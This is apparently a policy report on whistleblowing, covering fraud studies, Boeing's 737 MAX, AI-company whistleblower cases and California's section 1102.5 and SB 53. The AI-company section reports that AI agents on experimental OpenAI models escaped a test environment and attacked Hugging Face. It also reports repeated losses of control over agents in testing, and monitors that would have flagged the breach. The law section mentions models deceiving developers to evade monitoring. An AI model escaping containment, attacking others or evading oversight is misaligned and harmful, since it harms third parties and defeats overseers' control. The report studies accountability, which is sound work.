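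The whistleblower awards reduced the likelihood of fraud by 12% to 22%, depending on the method of calculation, and had no significant effect on audit fees. If 10% of companies would otherwise have cheated, about 8% or 9% still would. The programme is worthwhile because it costs honest companies very little, but it doesn't prevent most fraud.

In an earlier dissertation, Lee studied the state laws themselves, using differences in when states adopted them between 1987 and 2010. Exposure to one of these laws cut the probability of accounting fraud by 7%. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Do Corporate Whistleblower Laws Deter Accounting Fraud?* reports that companies took two to three years to respond, which suggests that managers had to see the threat become real before they changed their behavior.

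Wilde's *The Deterrent Effect of Employee Whistleblowing on Firms' Financial Misreporting* examined 317 listed companies whose employees had filed retaliation complaints with the Department of Labor between 2003 and 2010, according to POGO's *Whistleblowing Linked to Decrease in Financial Misconduct*. After the complaints, these companies became less likely than similar companies to misreport their finances and less aggressive in avoiding tax, and the change lasted at least two years. In Newswise's *Whistleblowers Make a Difference*, Wilde attributes this to managers realizing that regulators may look at them more closely after a complaint.

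Those are largely the years in which the department was dismissing most Sarbanes-Oxley complaints, so some of the employees in Wilde's sample probably lost their cases. Their companies may have cleaned up anyway, which would benefit shareholders but do little for the employees. The study doesn't cover whistleblowers who never filed a retaliation complaint, including all those whose employers treated them well.

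Listed companies also risk a fall in their share price. *Whistle-Blowing*, by Bowen, Call and Rajgopal, found that shares fell by an average of 2.8% relative to the market in the five days around an employee's public allegation, and by 7.3% when the employee alleged that the company had manipulated its earnings. For a company worth $10 billion, a 7.3% fall is $730 million, more than most regulators would fine it.

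Enforcement also tends to be tougher when an employee helps. Call, Martin and colleagues (2018), in *Whistleblowers and Outcomes of Financial Misrepresentation Enforcement Actions*, found that cases involving a whistleblower had higher fines, longer prison sentences for guilty executives and a faster start to proceedings. Insiders may give investigators better evidence, but people may also be more willing to report the worst frauds, which would attract heavy penalties anyway.

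### Who the whistleblowers were

Financial studies can show how often people report, but they reveal little about who reports or why. Beri and Baker's 30 cases, drawn from lists by the Government Accountability Project, an American nonprofit, and Wikipedia, help answer those questions. They spent 1.5 to 3 hours on each case, filling in 58 details from interviews and press reports. The cases span 15 industries, most commonly intelligence and energy.

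The typical whistleblower was a well-educated man of about 45 who was doing well in a large organisation. At least 90% of the sample were insiders, and roughly four in five of those were executives or mid-level employees. Between a fifth and a third had taken part in the wrongdoing. In at least two thirds of the cases, the organisation had already had a whistleblower, so one exposure had evidently not been enough to fix it.

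At least 87% of the 30 whistleblowers acted partly for moral reasons. At least a third also bore a grudge, and 27% had a financial motive. Beri and Baker compared several accounts of each case because whistleblowers have an incentive to describe themselves as principled, but motives are hard to establish from newspaper articles. The low figure for money is weak evidence about whether awards work, because only four of the 30 had used a legal route that could have paid them.

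Fear was common even among these people, all of whom eventually spoke. At least 43% feared retaliation and at least 47% feared losing the respect of those around them. Four received death threats. Beri and Baker cite a separate study of 26 whistleblowers in the pharmaceutical industry, half of whom reported stress-related health problems such as panic attacks and insomnia.

Only four of the 30, or 13%, sought anonymity, and two of those four were later identified. The 13% figure is almost certainly too low for whistleblowers in general, because the lists included only famous people and someone who stays anonymous rarely becomes famous. More than a third of the employees in the fraud study by Dyck and colleagues had hidden their names.

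### Boeing's 737 MAX

Insiders at Boeing had raised concerns before two of its 737 MAX airliners crashed, off Indonesia in October 2018 and in Ethiopia in March 2019. The crashes killed 346 people. On both flights, flight-control software called MCAS acted on a false reading from a single sensor and repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down.

Years earlier, at least one Boeing engineer had asked whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of one sensor, but Boeing kept the design. The US House transportation committee's final report on the aircraft, from September 2020, describes the engineer's December 2015 email.

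Boeing was also warned from inside the factory. In June 2018 Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the plant near Seattle that assembled the aircraft, told the head of the 737 programme that exhausted workers and a punishing schedule were putting quality at risk. He urged him to stop the production line, but it kept running. After the first crash Pierson wrote to the chief executive and then to the board, whose members received the letter less than a month before the second crash. Pierson was worried about workmanship, and investigators put much of the blame on the design of MCAS, so a halt in production might not have saved either aircraft. But it would have given Boeing a reason to examine the troubled programme more closely.

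The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) was badly placed to catch problems that Boeing's managers had let pass, because it had delegated much of the aircraft's certification work to Boeing employees who acted on its behalf. In a 2016 survey of these employees, which the committee obtained, 39% said they perceived undue pressure and 29% worried about what would happen if they reported it. After the first crash, FAA analysts estimated that, without a fix, the MAX could suffer about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet, but the agency let it keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

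In January 2021 Boeing agreed to pay more than $2.5 billion, most of it compensation to airlines, to resolve a criminal charge that it had conspired to defraud the FAA. Stronger protection from retaliation might have brought more witnesses to the FAA, and sooner. It would have done little for the engineer's question or Pierson's letters, because both people had already spoken up.

### What carries over to AI

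Employees in finance expose fraud largely because they come across it at work, while outsiders have to look for it. Dyck and colleagues estimate that access to inside information made a potential whistleblower 15 percentage points more likely to expose a fraud. The advantage disappeared when they gave more weight to the biggest cases, presumably because journalists and investors will search public accounts when enough is at stake. AI companies publish much less, so insiders should matter more there than in finance, even in the largest cases.

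Finance has other advantages that AI lacks, starting with more precise rules. Accountants have spent decades agreeing on what counts as revenue or debt, so an employee can point to a number and show that it is false. If the company later corrects its accounts, the correction supports the employee's claim. Many AI safety frameworks are worded so vaguely that an engineer can rarely show a violation as clearly.

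Listed companies must also have their accounts audited every year. An investigator who receives a tip about a false invoice can check it against audited records, bank statements and the auditor's own files. After 2002, auditors exposed more fraud than employees did, and their share grew after reforms that made them more independent of management and more open to blame. Some of the apparent success of whistleblowing in finance may be due to the system around it, in which auditors, regulators and shareholders' lawyers can carry through an inquiry that starts with a tip, and fewer institutions can do this for a tip about an AI company.

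The SEC is also a single national regulator that can impose penalties big enough to fund large awards. Awards based on the same percentages would be much smaller for AI whistleblowers if AI fines stayed small. An award of 10% to 30% of a $1 million fine would be $100,000 to $300,000. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported data showing median pay of about $557,000 a year for an engineer at Anthropic. The award would replace only a few months of the pay that the engineer was risking, whereas the healthcare employees who came forward had a chance at $35 million.

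## What has happened when AI company employees spoke up?

Daniel Kokotajlo, the best-known AI whistleblower, spent two years at OpenAI forecasting how AI would develop. He resigned in April 2024 because he thought the company was putting speed ahead of safety. OpenAI asked him to sign an agreement that would have barred him from criticising it for life. He refused, although he expected to forfeit equity worth about 85% of his family's net worth and had no prospect of a whistleblower award.

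### OpenAI's exit agreements

OpenAI had been asking departing employees to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a contract not to criticise the company, even with facts that were already public. The agreement also barred them from revealing that it existed. Anyone who refused to sign, or who later broke the agreement, risked losing their vested equity, the stake in OpenAI that they had already earned. The press estimated Kokotajlo's equity at $1.7 million to $2 million.

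The arrangement stayed secret for years because it silenced the people who knew about it. OpenAI seems to have used the threat to equity since 2017, according to *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo* by the AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI). AIWI helps insiders who want to report concerns, and it campaigns for AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies. Kokotajlo confirmed his refusal in a LessWrong comment on 11 May 2024, and six days later the journalist Kelsey Piper published an investigation of the agreements in Vox.

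OpenAI contacted Kokotajlo within three hours of the article's publication, and the next day its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that it would not cancel anyone's vested equity. The company told former employees that it had never done so. It released them from their promises not to criticise it, unless it had made the same promise to them, and said it would drop the clause from its standard exit agreement. Altman apologised and said he hadn't known that the contracts let OpenAI take back equity. Vox then reported evidence that senior leaders, including Altman, had approved those terms.

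OpenAI probably retreated so fast because anyone could read the contract and see what it did, and because the company could fix the problem with a memo. An engineer who reports a skipped biology test has to explain to people who can't see the results why the test mattered, and fixing the problem may delay a launch.

OpenAI's promises left some things unresolved. More than 500 people may have signed the agreements, according to a LessWrong post that AIWI cites, but only five have publicly confirmed that OpenAI released them. Others may have been released without saying so publicly. Kokotajlo still had to respect the confidentiality terms he had accepted when he joined. And because OpenAI had backed down voluntarily, competitors could still use the same contract.

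Anthropic's standard severance agreements contained similar terms until mid-2024. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish then wrote on LessWrong that the company had been removing them since 1 June and would not enforce those already signed. In January 2026 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, gave Anthropic 10 out of 10 for stating that no such contract can stop an employee from reporting a safety concern. OpenAI and Google each scored 7. Meta, xAI and three Chinese developers scored 0 because they had published no such assurance.

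### The Right to Warn letter and the complaint to the SEC

Kokotajlo and a former OpenAI engineer, Daniel Ziegler, helped organise the open letter of 4 June 2024, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven of the 13 signatories were current or former OpenAI employees, and the other two came from Google DeepMind. They warned of risks ranging from deeper inequality to human extinction, and asked AI companies to:

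- stop enforcing agreements that forbid criticism of the company over risks;
- give current and former employees an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent expert body;
- support a culture of open criticism;
- refrain from retaliating against people who make confidential information about risks public after other routes have failed.

The request about confidential information was the most demanding. It would have let employees decide when the other routes had failed, and companies have good reason to worry that a public disclosure might help someone steal their models. But if employees couldn't go public as a last resort, a company could ignore a complaint and keep it secret.

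OpenAI replied that it agreed rigorous debate is important, but it neither accepted nor rejected the signatories' requests. Google didn't answer journalists' questions. OpenAI later published its policy on raising concerns, in which it forbids retaliation and acknowledges that staff may report to government agencies. That is a much narrower right than the right to go public, which the signatories wanted.

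The signatories who gave their names don't appear to have damaged their careers. Neel Nanda kept his job at Google DeepMind and runs a research team there. William Saunders, formerly of OpenAI, told a Senate hearing in September 2024 that companies were racing ahead without knowing how to make advanced AI safe. He and Ziegler now work at Anthropic. But all four signatories who were still working at OpenAI signed anonymously.

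In July 2024 OpenAI whistleblowers alleged in a complaint to the SEC that the company's nondisclosure agreements broke federal whistleblower law by discouraging staff from warning regulators. The SEC already had the power to enforce that law with fines. Five senators wrote to Altman about the contracts and asked how OpenAI was meeting its safety commitments. In August Senator Chuck Grassley asked how many employees had sought permission to give information to federal authorities, and whether the SEC had opened an investigation.

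The SEC has not announced any action. A fine would have been for obstructing whistleblowers, and the law against that does not require OpenAI to keep its promises on testing or security.

### Dismissals that the two sides explain differently

OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner, a safety researcher, the same month Kokotajlo resigned. Aschenbrenner gave his account to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in June 2024. He had written a memo warning that OpenAI's security was too weak to stop foreign spies from stealing its most important secrets, and he sent it to board members after a security incident. The company gave him a formal warning. It later fired him for leaking, because he had shared a document about preparing for advanced AI with three outside researchers. He said that he had checked the document for sensitive material before sharing it, and that OpenAI told him the memo was the reason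 it fired him instead of giving him another warning.

Aschenbrenner took a memo about OpenAI's security to the company's board. The memo was relevant to OpenAI's promise to the White House to protect its model weights. The board could have ordered improvements but had no reason to penalise its own company. OpenAI told the *New York Times* that his concerns had not led to his dismissal, and disputed his description of its security.

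Devin Kim's case is now before a court. Kim joined xAI in 2024 as one of its early employees and rose to a leadership post within months. According to the lawsuit, as described by Claims Journal, Elon Musk expected the company to test its models properly, but Kim's supervisor, co-founder Jimmy Ba, ignored Musk's instructions and rejected the safeguards Kim proposed for the chatbot Grok. Kim says Ba fired him in September 2025, just before Kim was due to present on AI safety to the company's leaders.

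Kim sued xAI and its parent company, SpaceX, in a California state court in June 2026 for retaliation and wrongful discharge. Kim's lawyers argue that neglecting safety "virtually guaranteed" that xAI would break the law, in ways ranging from discrimination to the spread of weapons of mass destruction. The alleged lawbreaking matters because state laws mostly protect reports of illegal conduct, and xAI fired Kim before California's SB 53 took effect. No ruling has become public.

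In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive who had objected a few weeks earlier to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. The product was an "adult mode", according to the *Wall Street Journal*. OpenAI said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) argues that almost nobody in this position could prove retaliation, and that the colleagues who remain will conclude that speaking up is risky.

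The timing in each of these cases is suspicious but doesn't prove retaliation. Someone can raise a valid concern and also break a company rule, and an employer that wants to remove a critic can usually find a rule to cite. Outsiders can't see the personnel files that might show which happened. Kim's case could reveal more than the others if the court orders xAI to hand over internal messages, though many employment suits settle before then.

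### Leaks through journalists

For a 2026 collection of case studies, AIWI reviewed more than 70 cases of whistleblowing related to AI safety and published 22. Six involve people who gave their names. All six raised their concerns internally before going outside the company, and AIWI credits each with some change there. Kokotajlo is one of the six, and the table shows the others.

| Whistleblower | Concern | What followed |
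|---|---|---|
| Frances Haugen, Facebook | The company knew that its products caused harm and concealed it | Her testimony influenced online safety laws in the EU and UK |
| Jack Poulson, Google | A censored search engine for China | He resigned after about a month of seeking answers, and Google ended the project |
| Lukasz Krupski, Tesla | Vehicle and workplace safety | Tesla recalled 2 million vehicles; he won two legal cases and about £10,000, but can't find work |
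| Shane Jones, Microsoft | An image generator that produced violent and sexual pictures | Microsoft changed some safety features and kept the product on sale |
| Timnit Gebru, Google | Executives blocked her research on AI risks | She lost her job, and Google reorganised its work on AI ethics |

These famous cases can't show how often internal complaints succeed or speaking up changes a company. Most also concern consumer products or corporate conduct, with little connection to the severe risks that safety frameworks cover.

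The other 16 cases are anonymous disclosures to journalists between March 2025 and February 2026. AIWI found only six named disclosures over a much longer period, and concludes that anonymous reporting is now far more common than named disclosure. The exact ratio means little, because AIWI chose which cases to publish. The cases also predate the autumn of 2026, when several people at OpenAI and Anthropic spoke under their own names.

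An anonymous leak can still have a large effect if it includes a document. In August 2025 the press obtained more than 200 pages of Meta's internal chatbot rules, which allowed the chatbots to have romantic or sensual conversations with children. Meta's legal and engineering teams and its chief ethicist had approved the rules. Afterwards, 44 state attorneys general wrote to AI companies, and the Senate opened an investigation. The officials didn't need to know who the leaker was or trust them, because they could read the rules themselves.

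A leak in April 2025 had more to do with safety commitments. Insiders reported that OpenAI had cut testing of its main models from months to days and ran some tests on earlier versions instead of the released ones. They recalled that testers of a previous model had six months and did not find dangerous abilities until two months in. The report seems to have prompted no comparable official response. Attorneys general enforce laws that protect children, but in 2025 no American law specified how long OpenAI had to test a model.

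Six of the 16 leaks concern OpenAI and five concern xAI. Some xAI insiders gave accounts that fit Kim's, saying the company had only two or three safety staff for most of 2025. In September 2025, more than 30 current and former workers said Grok had produced child sexual abuse material at users' request.

Staying anonymous may be getting harder. In February 2026, insiders revealed that OpenAI's security team had built a version of ChatGPT with access to staff emails, documents and Slack messages. The team gave it news articles containing leaked information and used it to work out which employees had seen that information.

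### The Hugging Face attack and the October dismissals

In July 2026, AI agents running on experimental OpenAI models reached the internet from a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-source AI. Two employees had warned OpenAI's executives months earlier that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives replied that testing had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (Constantin, 2026) attributes this account to a letter by 20 House Democrats, who cite the *New York Times*. OpenAI had not mentioned the warnings when it answered an earlier letter about the attack.

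If the account is right, the employees used an internal channel as intended, identifying a specific weakness and telling people with the power to fix it before anyone was harmed. OpenAI has since supplied some evidence that better monitoring would have helped. In October it said that when it ran its new monitors on a replay of the incident, they flagged the breach more than 30 hours ahead.

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September, two months after the attack on Hugging Face, alarmed politicians more than any earlier disclosure had. Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, warned on X that AI could escape human control. His post drew more than 100 million views within days. Lawmakers called for new rules, according to Reuters' *‘AI could kill all humans’* (2026), and The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress*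 (2026) credits the post with getting three senators with opposing views on AI to back the same bill. The attack had probably made them more receptive. The speaker of New York's city council also asked Coxon to testify on a package of AI bills, according to The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026).

David Robinson, who had led transparency work on OpenAI's safety team, resigned soon afterwards. He argued in *The Atlantic* that AI companies should operate like nuclear plants (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI safety staffer quits, urges nuclear-style safeguards*). Both men mainly warned about how the industry works, and neither is known to have given authorities evidence that a company had broken a particular promise.

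Around the beginning of October, OpenAI fired three safety employees, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak and Balesni had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI had asked the nonprofit METR to audit the incident independently, and Korbak was METR's technical contact at OpenAI. OpenAI said the three had mishandled sensitive information. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company said it had found a pattern of misconduct, but did not give details or link the dismissals to METR or the attack.

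Korbak, Wang and Balesni replied in an open letter to OpenAI's safety committees, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They deny giving the press a story about how hard OpenAI's new Astra models were to monitor, and they answer the accusations separately.

- **Korbak** says OpenAI told him, but never put in writing, that it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR. The letter describes an unprecedented investigation in which the company was still working out its policies, and maintains that he tried to follow them as they stood.
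- **Balesni** was working with other companies on commitments to keep AI models' reasoning readable, so that people can check what the models are planning. He says that board members and senior executives knew about this work, and that he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them.
- **Wang** says OpenAI accused her of accessing an executive's email. The company had given her access for recruiting and failed to remove it when she asked. She says that she later opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

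In CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, OpenAI says a thorough investigation found that the researchers it fired had violated clear policies. The company had reportedly checked their personal phones and found disappearing messages switched on in Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at the safety group Redwood Research. Disappearing messages make it harder for an employer to establish what someone shared, which would worry any company with secrets. But many people use them routinely, and the researchers say they never gave OpenAI's confidential information to anyone outside the company.

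Both sides could be partly right. If OpenAI was writing its rules during the investigation, managers might sincerely have regarded a message as a breach while its sender considered it part of the job. Either way, the dismissals may deter colleagues, because staff who don't know what the three did wrong can't tell how to avoid it. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out how employees may work with outside safety groups. They also urged it to keep Altman's 12 September promise of ongoing, employee-like access for independent evaluators, because they feared the company would use the dismissals to justify restricting that access.

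The House Democrats, led by Greg Casar of Texas, wrote to Altman on 29 October. They called the three "apparent whistleblowers" and asked him to promise not to fire people who share safety information. They also asked him to say by 13 November what the researchers had shared and with whom, and whether OpenAI had fired anyone else for raising concerns. It is debatable whether the three were whistleblowers in the usual sense. By their own account, they weren't reporting wrongdoing, and Korbak's contact with METR was part of his job.

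Nolan (2026) argues in *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* that AI companies alone decide what the public learns about their safety incidents. This claim fits failures that stay inside a company, such as a skipped test, better than it fits the attack on Hugging Face, which the victim knew about.

### No known penalty for a broken safety commitment

As of early December 2026, no AI company employee's disclosure was publicly known to have led to a penalty for breaking a safety commitment. Disclosures had changed contracts and company policies and given legislators reasons to act. Grassley introduced a federal AI whistleblower bill in May 2025, and California included protections in SB 53. AIWI says these measures address problems that Kokotajlo helped expose, but acknowledges that nobody knows how directly he influenced them. An earlier California bill, SB 1047, already had whistleblower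 provisions.

One reason for the lack of penalties is that few disclosures alleged a broken commitment. Those that came closest went to people who couldn't impose a fine. Aschenbrenner wrote to OpenAI's board, the two employees who worried about monitoring told executives, and the insiders who described shortened tests spoke to journalists. By contrast, AIWI says Krupski's reports about Tesla to American regulators contributed to the recall of 2 million vehicles. Vehicle regulators could already demand a recall, but no agency had a similar power over an inadequately tested AI model.

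SB 53 has given Californian officials more to enforce since January 2026, but no employee report made under it has become public. Some may exist, since officials have good reason to keep a source's identity secret while they investigate. The best-known allegation of a breach came from an outside watchdog, the Midas Project. *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the group accused OpenAI in September of failing to publish risk assessments it had promised for its Astra models, including one on loss of control. The Midas Project didn't need an inside source because the accusation concerned a promise to publish.

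OpenAI could still face a penalty from a lawsuit that California's attorney general filed in November (ABC News, *California sues OpenAI, alleging AI development lacked adequate safeguards*, 2026). The state is seeking civil penalties under its unfair-competition and nuisance laws. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI told the public it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight when it was breaking its own internal policies. No court has ruled on these claims. If the state wins, OpenAI could have to pay for breaking its safety commitments.

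The complaint quotes current and former OpenAI employees on the danger of losing control of AI, but OpenAI says it learned of its agents' attack only when the victim, Hugging Face, told the company days later. Employees couldn't have reported an attack that nobody at OpenAI had noticed, although two of them had warned about the gap in monitoring that may have hidden it.

An employee who worked on OpenAI's agent tests could still help the case by telling the state's lawyers which records to ask for. OpenAI has admitted to the attorney general that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but the lawyers say it has refused to give them detailed information about all the incidents. They complain that it answered their subpoenas mostly with public material and a few dozen redacted messages.

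## Which reports does American law protect today?

If an OpenAI employee told California's lawyers which records to ask for, state law would probably forbid the company from punishing that employee, because the state is suing over alleged lawbreaking and California protects people who report suspected lawbreaking to the government. The protection would probably not apply if the employee gave the same information to a journalist. An employee who warned officials about a danger that broke no law might be protected, depending on their job.

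### No general federal protection

No federal statute protects private-sector whistleblowers in general, as the Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* explains. Congress has protected workers one industry or subject at a time. The Federal Railroad Safety Act covers railway workers who report safety violations, and the Food Safety Modernization Act covers people who make, process or transport food. The Occupational Safety and Health Act applies to employers generally, but it concerns danger to workers. Federal law therefore protects an engineer who complains to the federal workplace-safety agency about faulty wiring in a data centre, but usually not one who reports a skipped biological-weapons test.

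State statutes and court-made law fill some of the gaps. Judges typically let employees sue over a dismissal that violates a clearly established public policy, which often covers firing someone for exposing a threat to public safety. The details vary by state, and the Institute warns that employees will often struggle to predict the result, even with a lawyer's help. Luskin (2025), in *California’s New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections*, argues that California's version of this rule already gives AI employees significant rights. Both may be right, since a rule can be generous in court and still be too unpredictable to reassure someone deciding whether to report.

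### California's general law

Section 1102.5 of California's Labor Code is the most important statute for AI workers, because most of the leading developers have their headquarters in the state. It covers every public and private employee. Under the current text, from the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 497* (2023), an employee needs "reasonable cause to believe" that the information discloses a violation of a state or federal statute, or of a local, state or federal regulation, to be protected. A reasonable belief meets this standard even if it turns out to be wrong.

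The report must go to a government or law enforcement agency, to someone with authority over the employee, or to a colleague with authority to investigate or correct the problem. Employees may also testify to a public body holding an investigation or hearing. The list does not include journalists or outside safety groups. Tomek Korbak's messages to METR about the Hugging Face attack would probably have fallen outside section 1102.5 for that reason alone, even though the section protects reports that are part of someone's job.

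An employer also may not punish someone for refusing to take part in a violation or for being related to a whistleblower. *Whistleblower Protections*, from the California Chamber of Commerce, notes that the law also protects people whose employer merely believes they may report something. An engineer can therefore sue if a manager fires them after a surprise inspection because he wrongly suspects they reported the company.

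An employer that retaliates may have to reinstate the employee, restore benefits and pay lost wages, according to *Whistleblowers Are Protected*, a workplace notice from the California Labor Commissioner's Office. The employee can also receive a penalty of up to $10,000 for each violation, roughly a week's pay for the median Anthropic engineer, and a court can make the employer cover legal fees. If the employer retaliates within 90 days of the report, a related section of the code appears to create a presumption in the employee's favour, which the employer then has to rebut.

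Section 1102.5 doesn't protect employees who report a danger to the public that involves no violation of law. As the Institute for Law & AI points out, a tester who told the government that a new model could help someone make a biological weapon would have no protection under this section if releasing the model was legal. But the Labor Commissioner's notice lists unsafe working conditions among the subjects employees can report, so California protects warnings about danger to colleagues more readily than warnings about danger to the public.

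Section 1102.5 also has an exception for trade secrets, so it does not stop an employer from acting against someone who violates their confidentiality. The fact that a team skipped a test may not be a trade secret, but the code and results that prove it could be.

### What SB 53 adds

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), or SB 53, partly closes the first gap. Its whistleblower provisions apply to any "frontier developer", meaning a company that has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. But they protect only a covered employee, defined as someone "responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents".

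A critical safety incident can be any of the following:

- someone steals or tampers with model weights, causing death, injury or property damage;
- a catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm;
- a developer loses control of a model, causing death or injury;
- a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk.

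A biologist who tests models for weapons risks clearly qualifies as a covered employee. A security engineer who protects the model weights probably qualifies too, but a product manager who hears that the biologist's team cut its tests short probably doesn't.

Covered employees can make two kinds of protected disclosure. They can report that the developer has violated SB 53's safety and transparency rules, or that its activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to public health or safety resulting from a catastrophic risk. In both cases they need reasonable cause for their belief. A report of danger does not require anyone to have broken a law, but a single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to cause more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological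 or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

This list does not cover an example from the Institute for Law & AI, a model that provides extremely effective guidance on building conventional explosives and using them in terrorist attacks. The Institute was discussing an earlier draft, but the enacted law also leaves out conventional explosives, however many people they might kill.

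Covered employees can take their report to the attorney general, a federal authority, someone with authority over them, or another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. Luskin objects that the law doesn't specify whether it means California's attorney general or the federal one. This should matter little, because the US attorney general is a federal authority. Whether a member of Congress counts as a federal authority matters more, and Luskin is right that the text doesn't settle this.

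Large developers, those with annual revenue above $500 million, must also run an internal channel that lets covered employees report anonymously. An employee needs only a good-faith belief to use it, a lower standard than reasonable cause. The company must give the employee monthly updates on its investigation. At least once a quarter, it must share the reports and its responses with its officers and directors, except any whom a report accuses. Two OpenAI employees reportedly warned executives about weak monitoring, only for the executives to put speed first. A similar warning sent through this channel would have to reach the board.

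SB 53 gives an employee who suffers retaliation an advantage in court. The employee must show that the report was more likely than not a contributing factor in the punishment. The developer must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same for legitimate, independent reasons. California already used this test in ordinary whistleblower cases, and it suits disputes in which the company says it fired a critic for breaking a rule. But the employee must first have made a protected disclosure, and the three researchers OpenAI dismissed in October say they weren't reporting wrongdoing.

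A judge can also order temporary relief, such as putting the employee back to work, if there is reasonable cause to believe that a violation occurred. This could help someone who might otherwise spend years without a salary. In deciding whether to grant relief, the judge must consider whether the retaliation would frighten other covered employees. The order stays in force during an appeal, but the developer may still discipline the employee for unrelated conduct.

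Luskin criticises SB 53 for not specifying back pay, compensation or punitive damages, and for allowing companies to send disputes to private arbitration. The first problem may be less serious because SB 53 lets employees combine its remedies with those under other California laws, including section 1102.5. Luskin also wants stronger guarantees of confidentiality. SB 53 exempts covered employees' reports from public-records requests and lets them use the attorney general's existing whistleblower hotline. Officials must keep a caller's identity confidential during their initial review, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 53* (2025), but the employee has less assurance after that review.

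### How the bill narrowed before it passed

Early commentary on SB 53 describes a draft that differs from the final law, so a source's date matters. The Institute for Law & AI's guide, for example, describes a version that covered contractors as well as employees and set the threshold at 100 deaths or serious injuries. The final law lowered the threshold to 50, which makes a danger easier to report, but it protects far fewer people.

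The bill's first drafts would have protected a company's whole workforce, including contractors, along with its directors and officers, according to the San Francisco Public Press. Amendments in the first week of September 2025 limited the protection to employees whose work concerns critical safety incidents. The committee's analysis of 11 September lists the removal of contractors among the changes that addressed opponents' concerns. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, said soon afterwards that he couldn't recall many of the details. His spokesman said that the governor's office, tech companies, advocacy groups, safety experts and academics had taken part in the discussions, according to the outlet's article *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*.

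Critics say SB 53 appears to protect whistleblowers but leaves out most of the people who might become one. Margaux Ewen of The Signals Network, a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers, said the narrower definition threatened accountability. Tracy Rosenberg of Oakland Privacy, a local campaign group, said an employee would need a "crystal ball" to show that a risk could cause so much damage. San Francisco Public Press compared SB 53 with federal laws on aviation, motor vehicles and railways, and found that those laws protect any employee or contractor who reports a safety hazard.

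Under SB 53, a covered employee can report a "foreseeable and material risk" of catastrophe, or a violation of the law, before anyone has come to harm. The outlet also misread the law when it concluded that SB 53 protects people only after harm has occurred, except when they predict a catastrophe. The requirement of death or injury appears in the definition of a critical safety incident, which determines whose job is covered. Rosenberg's complaint about scale is stronger, although an employee needs only reasonable cause to believe the danger exists, not proof.

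Sunny Gandhi of Encode AI, one of the bill's sponsors, defended the compromise. He said that more people might use the law unfairly if too many had access to its protections, and that the companies had a legitimate interest in guarding their trade secrets. Wiener called the law bold because it protects warnings about practices that may be legal. Such protection already exists in other industries, but section 1102.5 didn't extend it to warnings about dangers to the public.

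Gandhi's argument better explains why the law excludes reports to journalists and competitors than why it excludes most employees. SB 53 protects only reports to authorities and to people inside the company. Protecting an ordinary engineer who warned the attorney general would not have allowed that engineer to publish a secret, though it would probably have given officials more reports to sort through.

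### Can any employee report a broken framework?

SB 53 may protect more people than the employees it defines as covered, because it also creates new violations that employees can report under section 1102.5. A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a safety framework. If it skips an evaluation it promised in the framework, it violates a state statute, and section 1102.5 protects any employee who reports such a violation. On this reading, section 1102.5 protects a salesperson who learns of the skipped evaluation and tells the attorney general, even though SB 53's own whistleblower provisions do not.

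The legislature seems to have intended this result, since SB 53 preserves "the rights of employees who are not covered employees to report violations". The clause's meaning is fairly plain when read with section 1102.5, though Luskin finds it unclear. METR reads the two laws together in the same way and says that all California-based employees can report, for example, a breach of a company's published safety policy.

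The argument applies only to large developers, because only they must have a framework, and SB 53 defines a framework as covering only how the company manages catastrophic risk. A promise about bias or copyright would probably not count, nor would one in a separate policy or a blog post. If the framework allows managers to test "as appropriate", an employee may also struggle to show reasonable cause to believe that the managers violated it.

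Another problem could arise because SB 53 gives a developer 30 days to publish a material change to its framework. A company accused of skipping an evaluation might reply that it had already dropped the requirement and was about to publish the new version. An employee who had seen only the old version would probably still have had reasonable cause to report, but the company might escape any penalty.

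A false statement is sometimes easier to report than a violation of a company's safety framework. SB 53 forbids every frontier developer, large or not, from making a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk or how it manages that risk, unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. If managers skip half the tests and publish a report claiming they ran them all, any California employee who knows the truth can report the lie under section 1102.5.

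### New York and Illinois

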